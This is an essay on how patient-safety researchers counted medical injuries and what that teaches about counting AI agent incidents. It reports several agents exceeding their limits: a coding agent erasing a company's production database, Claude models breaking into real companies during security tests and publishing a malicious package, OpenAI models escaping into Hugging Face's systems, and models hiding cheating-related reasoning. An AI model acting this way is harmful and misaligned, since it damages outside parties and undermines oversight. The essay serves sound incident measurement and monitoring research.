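# Counting medical errors, and what it teaches about counting accidents caused by AI agents

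## Errors, injuries and rates: the basic ideas

Patient safety is the study and prevention of injuries caused by health care rather than by the patient's illness. Examples are a drug overdose, an infected surgical wound, or a cancer that a doctor should have found a year earlier. Much of the field consists of counting how many patients a hospital injures, out of how many it treats, and how many of those injuries the staff could have prevented. People who build, regulate and study AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer) face much the same questions about accidents, and medicine has been working on them for several decades longer.

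Researchers were already studying medical harm in the 1950s, and the early studies found injury rates little different from those reported fifty years later (Wears and Sutcliffe, *Halting Steps*, 2019). For most of that time medical injury stayed out of public view. The Institute of Medicine (IOM), an American body that advised on health policy, suggested in *To Err Is Human* (2000) that this was because medical accidents usually hurt one person at a time, so they rarely reach the front page as the Challenger explosion did. Each case looked like bad luck or one doctor's misconduct. A speaker quoted by the Harvard Chan School said the older attitude "regarded error as failure of character".

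Disputes over malpractice prompted the first large counts. Insurance premiums for American doctors jumped in the mid-1980s and the profession spoke of a crisis, but nobody knew how many patients negligent care injured, so a Harvard team reviewed the records of New York hospitals. The public campaign came later, with the release of *To Err Is Human* in 1999. Leape (2021), a surgeon turned researcher who sat on the report's committee, recalls the planning in *When the IOM Speaks*. The committee asked people from print and broadcast media how to get the public's attention, and they advised it to keep the message simple and to supply a victim and a villain. Patients were the obvious victims. The committee chose a defective health care system as the villain rather than careless doctors, partly in the hope of keeping the medical profession on its side.

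### Error and injury

Researchers define errors and injuries separately because hospital patients are often injured when nobody made an error, and errors often injure no one.

The Institute of Medicine, following the psychologist James Reason, defines an error as a planned action that does not go as intended, or as the use of a wrong plan. A doctor who picks the right drug and means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg has made an error of execution. A doctor who prescribes the drug they intended, but for a wrong diagnosis, has made an error of planning. Both kinds of error involve a plan, so nobody can call an action an error without some idea of what the person was trying to do.

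An adverse event is an injury that comes from medical care rather than from the patient's disease. The definition does not require fault, so errors and adverse events can occur together or separately, as they do here with a single kind of drug.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | Nobody checks the record of a patient with a documented antibiotic allergy. The patient gets the antibiotic and has a reaction. | A patient with a penicillin allergy gets penicillin and, by luck, does not react. |
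| **No error** | A patient with no history of drug allergy takes an antibiotic and has an allergic reaction. | A patient with no allergy takes the right antibiotic and recovers. |

Both examples of harm come from the Institute of Medicine. The example of the lucky patient comes from a glossary by the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts patient safety agency. The last cell is ordinary care, which is most of what happens in a hospital.

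Researchers who count injuries are counting the left-hand column, while those who count errors are counting the top row. The two counts share only one cell, so two careful studies of the same ward can produce very different numbers. In *Incidence of medication errors in a Moroccan medical intensive care unit*, reviewers checked 4,942 drug orders and found 492 medication errors, 113 events that could have injured a patient, and 8 that did. Even if errors caused all 8 injuries, there were about sixty errors for each one.

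Adverse events are either preventable or not. The Institute of Medicine defines a preventable adverse event as one that results from error, which is the top left cell of the table. AHRQ PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, also includes harm that follows when staff fail to apply an accepted method of prevention. In practice, a reviewer reads the record and judges whether the injury would have happened if staff had followed accepted practice. That judgement depends on which injuries medicine can prevent at the time. When researchers find a way to stop a kind of infection, reviewers start calling such infections preventable, so a hospital's count of preventable injuries can rise even if no more patients are harmed.

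Negligence is narrower still. In law, care is negligent when it falls below what one could reasonably expect of an average physician qualified to treat that patient. AHRQ PSNet reproduces two cases from the New York study that illustrate the distinction. In one, a patient had a stroke during angiography, an X-ray examination of the blood vessels. The patient needed the examination and was not at high risk of a stroke, and the doctors performed it properly, so the reviewers recorded an adverse event without negligence. In the other, a middle-aged man with rectal bleeding had only a limited examination of the lower bowel, and his physician reassured him when the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The reviewers thought a proper work-up might have found the cancer while it was still curable, and they judged the care negligent.

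The second case is also an omission, which is harm from something the staff should have done but didn't. The reviewers could count the man's cancer as an injury from treatment because the staff missed the chance to diagnose it early, even though they did not cause it. Omissions are hard to count because a test that nobody ordered leaves no entry in the record.

A near miss is an error or dangerous event that could have caused harm but did not. The AHRQ primer gives the example of a nurse who brings pills into a shared room and hands them to the wrong patient, who notices and gives them back. *Patient Safety Definitions*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American nonprofit, instead defines a near miss as an event that never reached a patient. The pills did reach a patient, so IHI would count the same episode as an incident without harm.

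Near misses interest safety researchers because they are so common. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) estimates that they occur 7 to 100 times as often as adverse events, but says that systems for reporting them are much less common than systems for reporting adverse events. The wide range probably reflects differences in definitions as well as real differences between hospitals.

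### Events divided by exposure

Suppose one hospital admits 1,000 patients in a year and records 40 injuries, while another admits 10,000 and records 100. The first has 4 injuries per 100 patients and the second has 1. If the patients were equally ill and both hospitals looked equally hard for injuries, the second hospital is safer, even though it recorded more injuries.

What makes the comparison possible is a rate:

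rate = number of events ÷ exposure

Exposure is the amount of activity in which harm could have occurred. Hospitals measure it in admissions, drug orders or patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day). Without it, a count of accidents cannot show whether a hospital or a machine is safe, since a high count may come from dangerous work or simply from a lot of work. Between October 1993 and June 1995, for instance, 324 Australian general practitioners volunteered reports of 805 incidents. The reports are useful for learning what kinds of thing go wrong, but as the Institute of Medicine points out, they cannot show how often, because nobody knows how many patients were at risk.

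The numerator can also be badly wrong. In one American hospital, researchers found 54 people who had suffered an adverse drug event over six months. Staff had filed an incident report or called the pharmacy hotline for only three of them, so anyone relying on those reports would have thought drug injuries were rare.

Even when the count is good, someone has to choose the exposure to divide it by. The Moroccan study reports its 492 errors as 10 per 100 orders, 780 per 100 admissions, and 967 per 1,000 patient-days. That is one error for every ten orders, nearly eight per admission, and about one per patient per day. All three rates are correct, but they give quite different impressions.

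The choice of denominator can also change the conclusion. In a study of 4,031 admissions that the Institute of Medicine describes, intensive care units had 19 preventable or potential drug injuries per 1,000 patient-days, nearly twice the rate of other wards. Patients in intensive care also receive more drugs, and each drug is another opportunity for something to go wrong. When the researchers adjusted for the number of drugs, the difference disappeared, so the higher rate per patient-day does not show that intensive care is more careless.

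### AI agents and their transcripts

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by interacting with the world autonomously. Most current agents are built around a language model. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, passes the model its inputs and lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent asked to repair a program might open some files, run the program, read the error message, change a line and run the program again. It might continue like this for hours without anyone approving the individual steps.

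A run is one attempt at one task, and its transcript is the stored record of that attempt. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the transcript's contents as the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. A transcript is recorded automatically, whereas a hospital chart holds what busy clinicians chose to write down. The transcript also often includes reasoning that shows what the agent was about to do and why. This makes errors considerably easier to judge, because an error is either a departure from a plan or a bad plan.

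The transcript is not a complete record. An agent can end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the only way to know is to check the airline's database for the reservation. Anthropic calls that final state of the world the outcome and keeps it separate from the transcript. The reasoning in a transcript can also mislead. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers which found that penalising a model for reasoning about how to cheat on its task can lead it to hide the behaviour. They also point out that public databases of AI incidents usually lack the reasoning, because these databases depend on what companies volunteer.

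The term "AI incident" has no agreed definition. Ezell and colleagues define it as an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm. Like "adverse event", this covers harm whether or not anything malfunctioned. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the harms that qualify, including injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property. It uses "hazard" for events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. A hazard is similar to a near miss but broader, because a dangerous situation can qualify before anything has gone wrong. Other databases and laws define incidents differently, and some include near misses.

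The table for hospitals works for agents with little change.

| | Harm | No harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Error** | A coding agent wrongly deletes a company's live database, and its service goes down for 30 hours. | An agent deletes the wrong file, and the user restores it from a backup before anyone needs it. |
| **No error** | AI tools find real bugs in the Linux kernel, and the correct reports arrive in such numbers that the maintainers cannot keep up without extra help. | An agent repairs a bug, the program works, and nobody is worse off. |

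The deleted database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor misinterpreted a routine task in April 2026 and erased the database and its backups. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* reports that when the company's founder asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had guessed and had not understood the command before running it. An explanation generated afterwards is weaker evidence than the transcript of the run, but if this one is right, the agent made an error of planning. It ran the command it meant to run, based on a wrong guess about what the command would do.

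The cloud provider, Railway, later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* adds that Railway widened its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours. The case stays in the top left cell because of the outage. But if such a delay had applied to the agent's command, the command might have caused no harm, and the event would have been a near miss. The number of injuries an agent causes therefore depends partly on the safeguards around it, just as a penicillin error does less damage on a ward where a pharmacist checks the orders.

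It is less clear whether the kernel reports count as harm. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who recalls two or three reports a week on the kernel's security list about two years earlier and now sees five to ten a day. Most of them are correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The volunteers have more work, but Linux users get their bugs fixed, and a strict reading of the OECD's list of harms might exclude the extra work. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes maintainers elsewhere who face a similar flood of reports from autonomous agents, except that those reports are vague and faulty. Both kinds of report place much the same burden on the person reading them, but only the faulty ones involve an error, so a count of agents' mistakes would miss the correct ones.

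AI agents can also make errors of omission. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffold does not show it all the error messages. The transcript of such a run may show no obvious error.

Exposure is in one respect easier to measure for agents than for patients, because computers log every run. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about two per 100,000, in which Claude models reached real outside systems during security tests. But a run can be a single command, comparable to a drug order, or a day's work, comparable to a whole hospital stay. The rate per run will therefore change as agents take on longer tasks, even if they become no more error-prone.

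The Institute of Medicine could assume that doctors and nurses are trying to help, and look for the causes of error in their working conditions. With an AI agent, investigators need to check that assumption, because a harmful action may come either from a fault in the agent's surroundings, such as a missing safeguard, or from misalignment, meaning behaviour by the model that departs from what its developers or users intended. In most of the accidents above, capable systems seem to have been pursuing the task their users set. The question for accidents of that kind is whether people can count them as researchers learned to count injuries in hospitals, and whether counting them helps make them rarer.

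## The Harvard Medical Practice Study: finding injuries in 30,000 hospital records

The Harvard team wanted to know how many patients New York's hospitals had injured in 1984. The hospitals it studied had discharged 2,671,863 people that year, far too many for doctors to read every record, and most records would contain no injury. The team therefore took a random sample, had nurses and records staff screen it quickly, and gave doctors only the records that looked suspicious. Researchers call this two-stage chart review, and teams in several other countries have since copied it. The method suits any large collection of records in which harm is rare and expert readers are expensive, which could include transcripts of AI agents.

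### Sampling, screening and judging

The team needed a definition that reviewers could apply to a written record. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, counted an adverse event only if it prolonged the patient's stay or left the patient with a disability at discharge. A rash that cleared up within a day and didn't prolong the stay would not count.

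The researchers randomly selected 51 acute care hospitals in New York and then drew 31,429 patient records from them. An earlier study in California had found injuries in 4.6% of 20,864 records, but it used a convenience sample (records that were easy to get), so nobody could tell whether the figure held for the whole state. Random sampling allowed the Harvard team to estimate the total number of injuries in New York. The team took extra records from risky but uncommon specialties, such as neurosurgery, to have enough cases, and corrected for this at the end.

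Nurses and records analysts then checked each record against 18 criteria, similar to what later researchers call triggers. The Australian researchers who borrowed the method also used 18, including an unexpected death, an infection caught in hospital and an unplanned return to the operating theatre. The screeners only had to notice whether a record met any of the criteria, not decide whether anyone had injured the patient. A single match was enough to send the record on.

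Two doctors, usually specialists in internal medicine or surgery, independently read each record that the screeners had flagged. Each doctor scored, on a scale up to 6, how confident they were that medical care, rather than the disease, had caused an injury. If the score was above 1, the doctor also rated the patient's disability and judged whether the care had been negligent, again scoring their confidence. The study counted an adverse event if the average confidence that care had caused the injury was 4 or higher, which roughly means the reviewers thought it more likely than not. When the two doctors disagreed about whether there had been an adverse event, a supervising physician reviewed the case.

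| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Records the team sampled | 31,429 |
| Records it found and screened | 30,195 |
| Records that met at least one criterion | 7,817 |
| Records that doctors read | 7,743 |
| Adverse events the doctors identified | 1,278 |
| Adverse events that counted towards the rate | 1,133 |

The results rest on 30,121 records, which are the 7,743 that doctors read plus the 22,378 that met none of the criteria.

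The last step in the table, from 1,278 events to 1,133, avoids counting the same injury twice. A surgeon may injure a patient in March and nobody may notice until the patient comes back in May, so the team assigned each injury to the hospital stay in which it was discovered. They dropped 145 injuries that happened during the sampled stay but were discovered later. They kept 319 that happened during an earlier hospital stay and were discovered in the sampled one, reasoning that these would make up for injuries that happened during the sampled stays but weren't discovered then. They also kept 167 injuries from outpatient care. Only 647 of the 1,133 injuries both happened and were discovered during the sampled stay, so the study's rate isn't exactly a patient's chance of injury during one hospital stay.

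Finally, the team weighted the sample to estimate figures for the whole state. Each record stood for about 89 discharges on average, though records from specialties that had been sampled more heavily stood for fewer. Weighting raised the share of injuries due to negligence from 25% (280 of 1,133) to 27.6%.

### What the doctors found

The team estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7% of admissions (95% confidence interval 3.2% to 4.2%). For the whole state, they estimated 98,609 adverse events in the year, of which 27,179 involved negligence, or about one for every hundred admissions.

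Most of the injured patients recovered within a month, but more than one injury in eight ended in death.

| Outcome | Share of adverse events | Estimate for New York | Share due to negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery within a month | 56.8% | 56,042 | 22.2% |
| Recovery in one to six months | 13.7% | 13,521 | 24.4% |
| Recovery after more than six months | 2.8% | 2,762 | 29.6% |
| Permanent disability of up to 50% | 3.9% | 3,807 | 22.8% |
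| Permanent disability of more than 50% | 2.6% | 2,550 | 34.4% |
| Death | 13.6% | 13,451 | 51.3% |
| Reviewers could not judge | 6.6% | 6,477 | 30.7% |

The reviewers blamed negligence for about half of the deaths but for less than a quarter of the injuries that healed within a month. Negligent care may cause more serious injuries. But the reviewers could see from the record how each case had ended, and people who know that a patient died may judge the care more harshly. The study cannot separate these explanations.

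The study's count of deaths can also include patients who were already dying. Brennan and colleagues describe a comatose patient on a ventilator, with lung cancer that had spread. A doctor inserting a catheter punctured the patient's lung. The patient might have lived only hours or days longer without the accident, but the study would count this as a death from medical injury. The reviewers did not estimate how much longer each patient would have lived, and the researchers warned against comparing their total directly with deaths in car accidents, whose victims are usually younger and healthier. Such comparisons became common after others used the study to estimate deaths for the whole United States.

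*The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991) sorted the same 1,133 injuries by kind. Operations accounted for 48%, mostly through wound infections, technical complications such as bleeding, and late complications. Drugs caused 19%, more than wound infections or any other single kind of injury. Some of the drug injuries, such as bleeding in patients on blood thinners, came from mistakes in giving or monitoring the drug.

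Failures of diagnosis were less common, at 8% of injuries, but the reviewers judged 75% of them negligent, compared with 17% of the injuries from operations. Nearly half of the diagnostic failures left the patient dead or disabled for more than six months, compared with 14% of drug injuries. Far more injuries occurred in operating rooms than in emergency rooms, but the reviewers attributed only 14% of them to negligence, compared with 70% of those in emergency rooms.

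The reviewers found at least one error of management in 58% of the injuries, about twice the share they called negligent. Leape and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who operates on a patient with all the usual signs of appendicitis and finds a healthy appendix. The diagnosis was an error, but it was not negligent, because a competent surgeon would have done the same. The team therefore thought that hospitals could already prevent many injuries for which nobody deserved blame, for example with a computer system that blocks a drug from being dispensed to a patient with a known allergy to it.

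Injury rates varied widely between specialties, from 0.6% of admissions for newborns to 16.1% in vascular surgery, but the share of injuries that involved negligence did not differ significantly. Leape and colleagues suggest that neurosurgeons are probably no more prone to error than dermatologists, but that a brief lapse during brain surgery does far more harm than a delay in diagnosing a rash. The specialties that patients sued most often, such as neurosurgery, had more injuries but not a larger share of negligent ones. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, notes that rates at individual hospitals ranged from 0.2% to 7.9%. Some of that variation must also come from differences in what the hospitals do and whom they treat.

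### What the records could not show

A chart review can find only what somebody wrote down, so the reviewers would have missed a brief drug reaction that nobody noted. They also couldn't detect most negligence that did no harm, so the study measured the consequences of negligent care rather than how often care was negligent.

Even when the record showed an injury, it often did not show the cause. Leape and colleagues give the example of a hospital failing to diagnose an ectopic pregnancy, one that develops outside the womb. The doctor may not have thought of it, the equipment for the test may have been broken, or nobody may have reported the result. The patient may also have missed the test, in which case the study would not have called the outcome an adverse event. Most hospital records would look much the same in all these cases, so they are a poor guide to prevention and occasionally leave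 it unclear whether an injury should be counted.

The study also missed some harm that appeared after discharge. Reviewers could read later records from the same hospital but not those in doctors' private offices. The team's timing rule helped in part, because some sampled patients had come in with injuries from earlier care, but it could not capture patients who went home and died before reaching a hospital. Leape and colleagues argue that injuries that never bring a patient back to hospital are unlikely to be serious, unless they kill quickly.

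The screening could also miss records that contained injuries. To check this, supervisors rescreened 1% of all records without seeing the original answers. Taking the supervisors' results as correct, the team calculated that the original screeners had flagged 89% of the records they should have flagged (a sensitivity of 89%). If the missed records contained injuries as often as the flagged ones, the true injury rate would be about 4.2% instead of 3.7%.

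The supervisors used the same form, however, so their check could reveal criteria that a screener had overlooked but not injuries that the criteria had missed. The Australian team later tested the criteria themselves by having a doctor fully review 413 records that had met none of them. The doctor found adverse events in three. At that rate, the screen would have missed about 58 admissions with adverse events among all 7,979 such records in that study. It caught 2,353, which suggests a sensitivity of nearly 98%. Three cases are not many to extrapolate from, but the result suggests that doctors don't need to read every record.

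The Harvard team also worried about the records that hospitals could not find. If hospitals were more likely to lose the files of patients they had injured, the study's injury rate would be too low. The researchers went back to six hospitals and recovered 154 of 326 missing records. Of these, 2.5% contained adverse events, which is lower than the main result, although more than half of the missing files were still not found.

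Finally, the team had other reviewers repeat the process on 318 records from two hospitals. The two sets of reviewers agreed reasonably well about which patients had suffered an adverse event but much less well about negligence, a difficulty that affects nearly all later work on preventable harm. Their totals, 48 adverse events in one review and 56 in the other, were closer than their individual judgements because many of the disagreements cancelled out. A count can therefore be roughly right even when many of the judgements behind it are disputable.

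### Injuries and lawsuits

Before the study, malpractice claims were an obvious way to measure bad care, since every claim leaves a legal record that costs nothing extra to collect. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues (1991) tested this measure in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* by matching the sampled patients to statewide data on claims.

The researchers found 47 malpractice claims among the 30,195 patients whose records they had located on their first visits. Of the 280 patients whom the reviewers judged to have suffered a negligent injury, only 8 had filed a claim. After weighting, the rate was about 1.5%. Most of the claims came from patients in whom the reviewers had found no negligent injury.

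The totals alone don't show how poorly malpractice claims matched negligent injuries. New York had an estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 malpractice claims, a ratio of 7.6 to 1. Localio and colleagues point out that most of the claims did not come from patients whom negligence had injured, so it would be wrong to conclude from these totals that about 13% of those patients sued.

The Doctors Company, an insurer that defends doctors, gives more detail on the 51 claims the team found, including 4 from records that turned up late. The Harvard reviewers saw no evidence of any medical injury in 26 of them, and evidence that malpractice had caused an injury in only 9. The insurer has an interest in showing that lawsuits are unfounded, and some claimants may have known things that nobody wrote in the chart. The reviewers' judgements of negligence were also unreliable, so a few of the mismatches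 between claims and negligence are probably their mistakes. But claims would be a good measure of negligent injuries only if the reviewers had made a great many such mistakes, enough to explain both the claims without negligence and the hundreds of negligent injuries without claims.

The 580 records that the team found late yielded 4 claims, more than four times the rate among the records it found at once. With so few claims, the difference may be due to chance. But lawsuits may also cause files to be moved from their usual place, in which case a search limited to the easiest records to find will tend to miss disputed cases.

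A later study, *Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado*, found an equally poor match between negligence and malpractice claims among patients treated in 1992. Elderly and poor patients were particularly likely to suffer negligent injuries without suing, perhaps because they had more trouble getting a lawyer. A hospital that treats many such patients could therefore injure more people than its neighbours and still face fewer lawsuits. Complaints about AI agents could mislead in a similar way, since some users never notice the harm and others blame the agent for problems it didn't cause.

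### Why Australia found nearly six times as many injuries

The New York figures came from one state in one year. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* (Thomas, Studdert and colleagues, 2000) tested whether those figures held elsewhere, using similar methods in Utah and Colorado. The study found adverse events in 2.9% of admissions among patients discharged in 1992. About 30% of the events involved negligence, according to AHRQ PSNet. Both results were close to New York's.

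Australian researchers expected a similar rate when they planned the Quality in Australian Health Care Study, which covered 14,179 admissions to 28 hospitals, also in 1992. They chose their sample size on the assumption that about 3.5% of admissions would involve an adverse event. They found that 16.6% did, which corresponds to about 470,000 admissions a year nationwide.

The Australian rates were higher at both stages of the review. Nurses flagged 44% of the records, compared with 26% in New York. Doctors then confirmed adverse events in about 40% of the flagged records, compared with 17% in New York. Either Australian hospitals were several times as dangerous as American ones, or reviewers in the two countries were counting different things.

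Investigators from the Australian study and the Utah and Colorado study compared their procedures to find out. *A comparison of iatrogenic injury studies in Australia and the USA I* (Thomas, 2000) lists five differences that mattered.

| | Australia | Utah and Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Links to earlier admissions** | Nurses passed on any record that showed one | Nurses applied time limits that depended on age |
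| **Confidence that care caused the injury** | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
| **Doctors who read each flagged record** | Two | One |
| **Events that counted** | All those associated with the sampled admission | Only those needed to work out how many occurred in a year |
| **Types of event** | Included some that the Americans left out | Narrower range |

All five could raise the Australian figure. A lower threshold lets in doubtful cases, such as a very sick patient who gets worse after treatment for unknown reasons. A second reader notices things that the first one missed. The Australian doctors initially disagreed about whether 1,375 records contained an adverse event, and after reviewing these again with a third doctor, they decided that 906 did.

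The Australian researchers estimated that their 16.6% would have been about 13% under the New York team's rule for which injuries to count. Suppose a surgeon injures a patient in 1990 and the patient has to return to hospital three times over the next two years. The Australian method could count the injury at any of those admissions, so a sample of admissions was more likely to include it. This is a reasonable way to measure how much hospital work injuries create, but it overstates how many new injuries occur.

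When the investigators reanalysed the Australian data with the American methods, the rates became 10.6% for Australia and 3.2% for Utah and Colorado. The gap fell from 13.7 percentage points to 7.4, so differences in method accounted for nearly half of the original gap. Australia's rate was still more than three times as high.

Thomas suggests that the rest may be due to worse care in Australia, or to differences in the records and the reviewers' behaviour. The Australian study's data give some evidence that records matter. Reviewers found adverse events in 18.4% of admissions when no part of the record was missing, but in only 11.5% when four parts were. A hospital can therefore look more dangerous because it keeps better records.

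The reviewers also had different purposes. The American studies grew out of disputes about malpractice, and the doctors reviewing the records had to judge whether other doctors had been negligent. The Australians wanted a less antagonistic study, so they had reviewers judge whether the injury was preventable instead. Doctors may be more willing to record an injury when doing so doesn't accuse another doctor of negligence.

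A further comparison sorted the events from both studies into 98 categories. The rates did not differ significantly in 38 of them, which contained 67% of the American events but only 28% of the Australian ones. The Australian excess therefore came mainly from particular kinds of event, whereas worse care across the board would probably have produced a more even excess. Differences in recording and judgement are a more likely explanation for much of the remaining gap, though care may also have been worse in some areas.

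Rafter (2017) later ruled out differences between countries by applying the criteria from several published studies to a single set of Irish records. The proportion of admissions with an adverse event still ranged from 8.6% to 17.0%, which means the choice of criteria alone could nearly double the rate.

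## Anthropic's search of 481 million AI transcripts

Developers of AI agents began going through their own records in 2026, and their counts also depended on which records they searched and what they looked for. On 21 July OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The accident led Anthropic to check whether its models had done anything similar.

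### Three searches

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which began on 23 July. The company looked at 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left a connection open. When the models couldn't find the flag where they were meant to look, they looked elsewhere. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the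 intrusion. A count based on victims' complaints would have missed both, much as malpractice claims missed most of the negligent injuries in New York.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Anthropic found a batch that the July search had missed. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, earlier than the other three. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. The model tried eight times during the run to give up, but a fault in the test software prevented it from ending the task. It found a way onto the internet and broke into an outsider's machine. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* adds that the run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

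Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many tests unrelated to security, training runs in which models learn by attempting tasks and receiving scores, and the logs of helper agents that other agents started. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. Claude then read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

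### The search as a chart review

The design closely resembles the one the Harvard team used in New York.

| | New York hospitals | Anthropic's widest search |
|---|---|---|
| **Records** | Random sample of 31,429 from 2.7 million discharges | About 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training |
| **First stage** | Nurses and records analysts applied 18 criteria | A scan looked for signs of internet access |
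| **Share sent on** | 26% | 1.9% |
| **Second stage** | Two doctors read each record independently | Claude read each transcript |
| **Result** | 1,133 adverse events | Four incidents, in seven runs |

The second stage was much harder for Anthropic because the events were so rare. About one in seven of the records that the New York doctors read contained an adverse event that counted towards the study's rate. Claude had to find seven runs among 9.2 million transcripts, or about one in 1.3 million. If it had wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless transcripts, it would have produced about 9,200 false alarms. Making Claude stricter would reduce that number but also make it more likely to miss a real incident.

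The July search found three of the four incidents now known, a sensitivity of 75%. That figure is an upper limit, because the search also missed any incident that nobody has found yet. One more such incident would lower it to 60%. Four cases are also too few for a precise estimate.

Anthropic seems to have missed the fourth incident in July because it wasn't among the 141,006 runs collected for review. To save time, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked some. The July reviewers probably didn't miss any equally serious incident in the runs they had, since the wider search found no others. The Harvard team had started from a list of discharges, so it knew that 1,234 records were missing and could go back to some of the hospitals to look for them. Anthropic seems to have had no such list in July, so it couldn't tell that its collection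 was incomplete.

It is also hard to know what the first scan of the 481 million transcripts missed. The Australian team tested its screen by having a doctor read 413 of the records it had not flagged. The same test would reveal little about Anthropic's search, which left about 472 million transcripts unread. If reviewers read 10,000 of those at random and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 contained one, but there could still be some 140,000 incidents. A better test would be to plant transcripts of staged intrusions and count how many the search catches. Finding the four known incidents again was a small test of this kind, but an easy one, because Anthropic designed the wider search after seeing them.

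In the second stage, a Claude model judged other Claude models. Two copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second reading adds less than a second doctor's review would. Doctors who review other doctors' work can also share their mistakes, but they at least have different training and habits.

The OpenAI case provides some evidence on this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, spent at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of words or word fragments long, and analysed them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the researchers worried that its summaries were too charitable.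 They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, but no team of people could have read the material in six days.

### Why four in 481 million is not a harm rate

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less than one per 100 million. The July search found three in 141,006, or about two per 100,000. Between the two searches, the number of incidents rose by one while the apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500. The rate fell because Anthropic had searched hundreds of millions more transcripts, not because Claude had become safer in those weeks. In many of the added transcripts, an incident of this kind was hardly possible because the model was working in a simulation that really was closed.

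The numerator is also poorly suited to calculating a rate. The first scan looked only for signs of internet access, so it could have missed an agent that wiped the wrong files on an isolated machine. Anthropic also reported only events at least about as serious as the four it already knew of, so lesser intrusions may have gone uncounted. Other researchers could apply the Harvard team's threshold, which was a longer hospital stay or a disability at discharge, but "similar severity" is harder to apply consistently.

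The count also leaves out at least one known incident, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from that testing separately. The New York reviewers' count had the same gap for private doctors' offices.

Even a perfect count of the incidents in these transcripts would not show how often Claude harms customers. In all four incidents, the model had instructions to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic later tested one set of those safeguards on the first three incidents and found that it would have blocked all three. This suggests that such break-ins are rarer in ordinary use. But customers also let agents work on live databases, where accidents like the PocketOS deletion can happen, and a search of tests and training would not find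 those accidents.

The number of events also depends on what one counts.

| Incident | Runs | What the model reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package | 1 | 15 systems that installed it, and a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | 4 | One company's application, with 433 user accounts by the model's own count |
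| An internal research model attacked machines near its target on the network | 1 | One company's system |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outsider after losing its target | 1 | One system, and one person's private information |

There are seven incidents if one counts runs, and four if one groups the runs by target. To measure how often the model makes the mistake, the four attacks by Opus 4.7 should probably be counted separately, because four agents made the mistake independently. They are one event in a count of the companies harmed.

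The Mythos 5 run looks by far the worst if one counts affected systems. The model had put its package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated systems to check them for malware. If so, the installations did much less damage than 15 break-ins would have. But one company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database. If one counts people instead, the Opus 4.7 incident is probably the largest, although Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had created some of the accounts.

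Such counts exist only because Anthropic searched its transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that finding out is expensive. A developer that never searched its records could therefore truthfully report no incidents.

### What a transcript shows, and where it misleads

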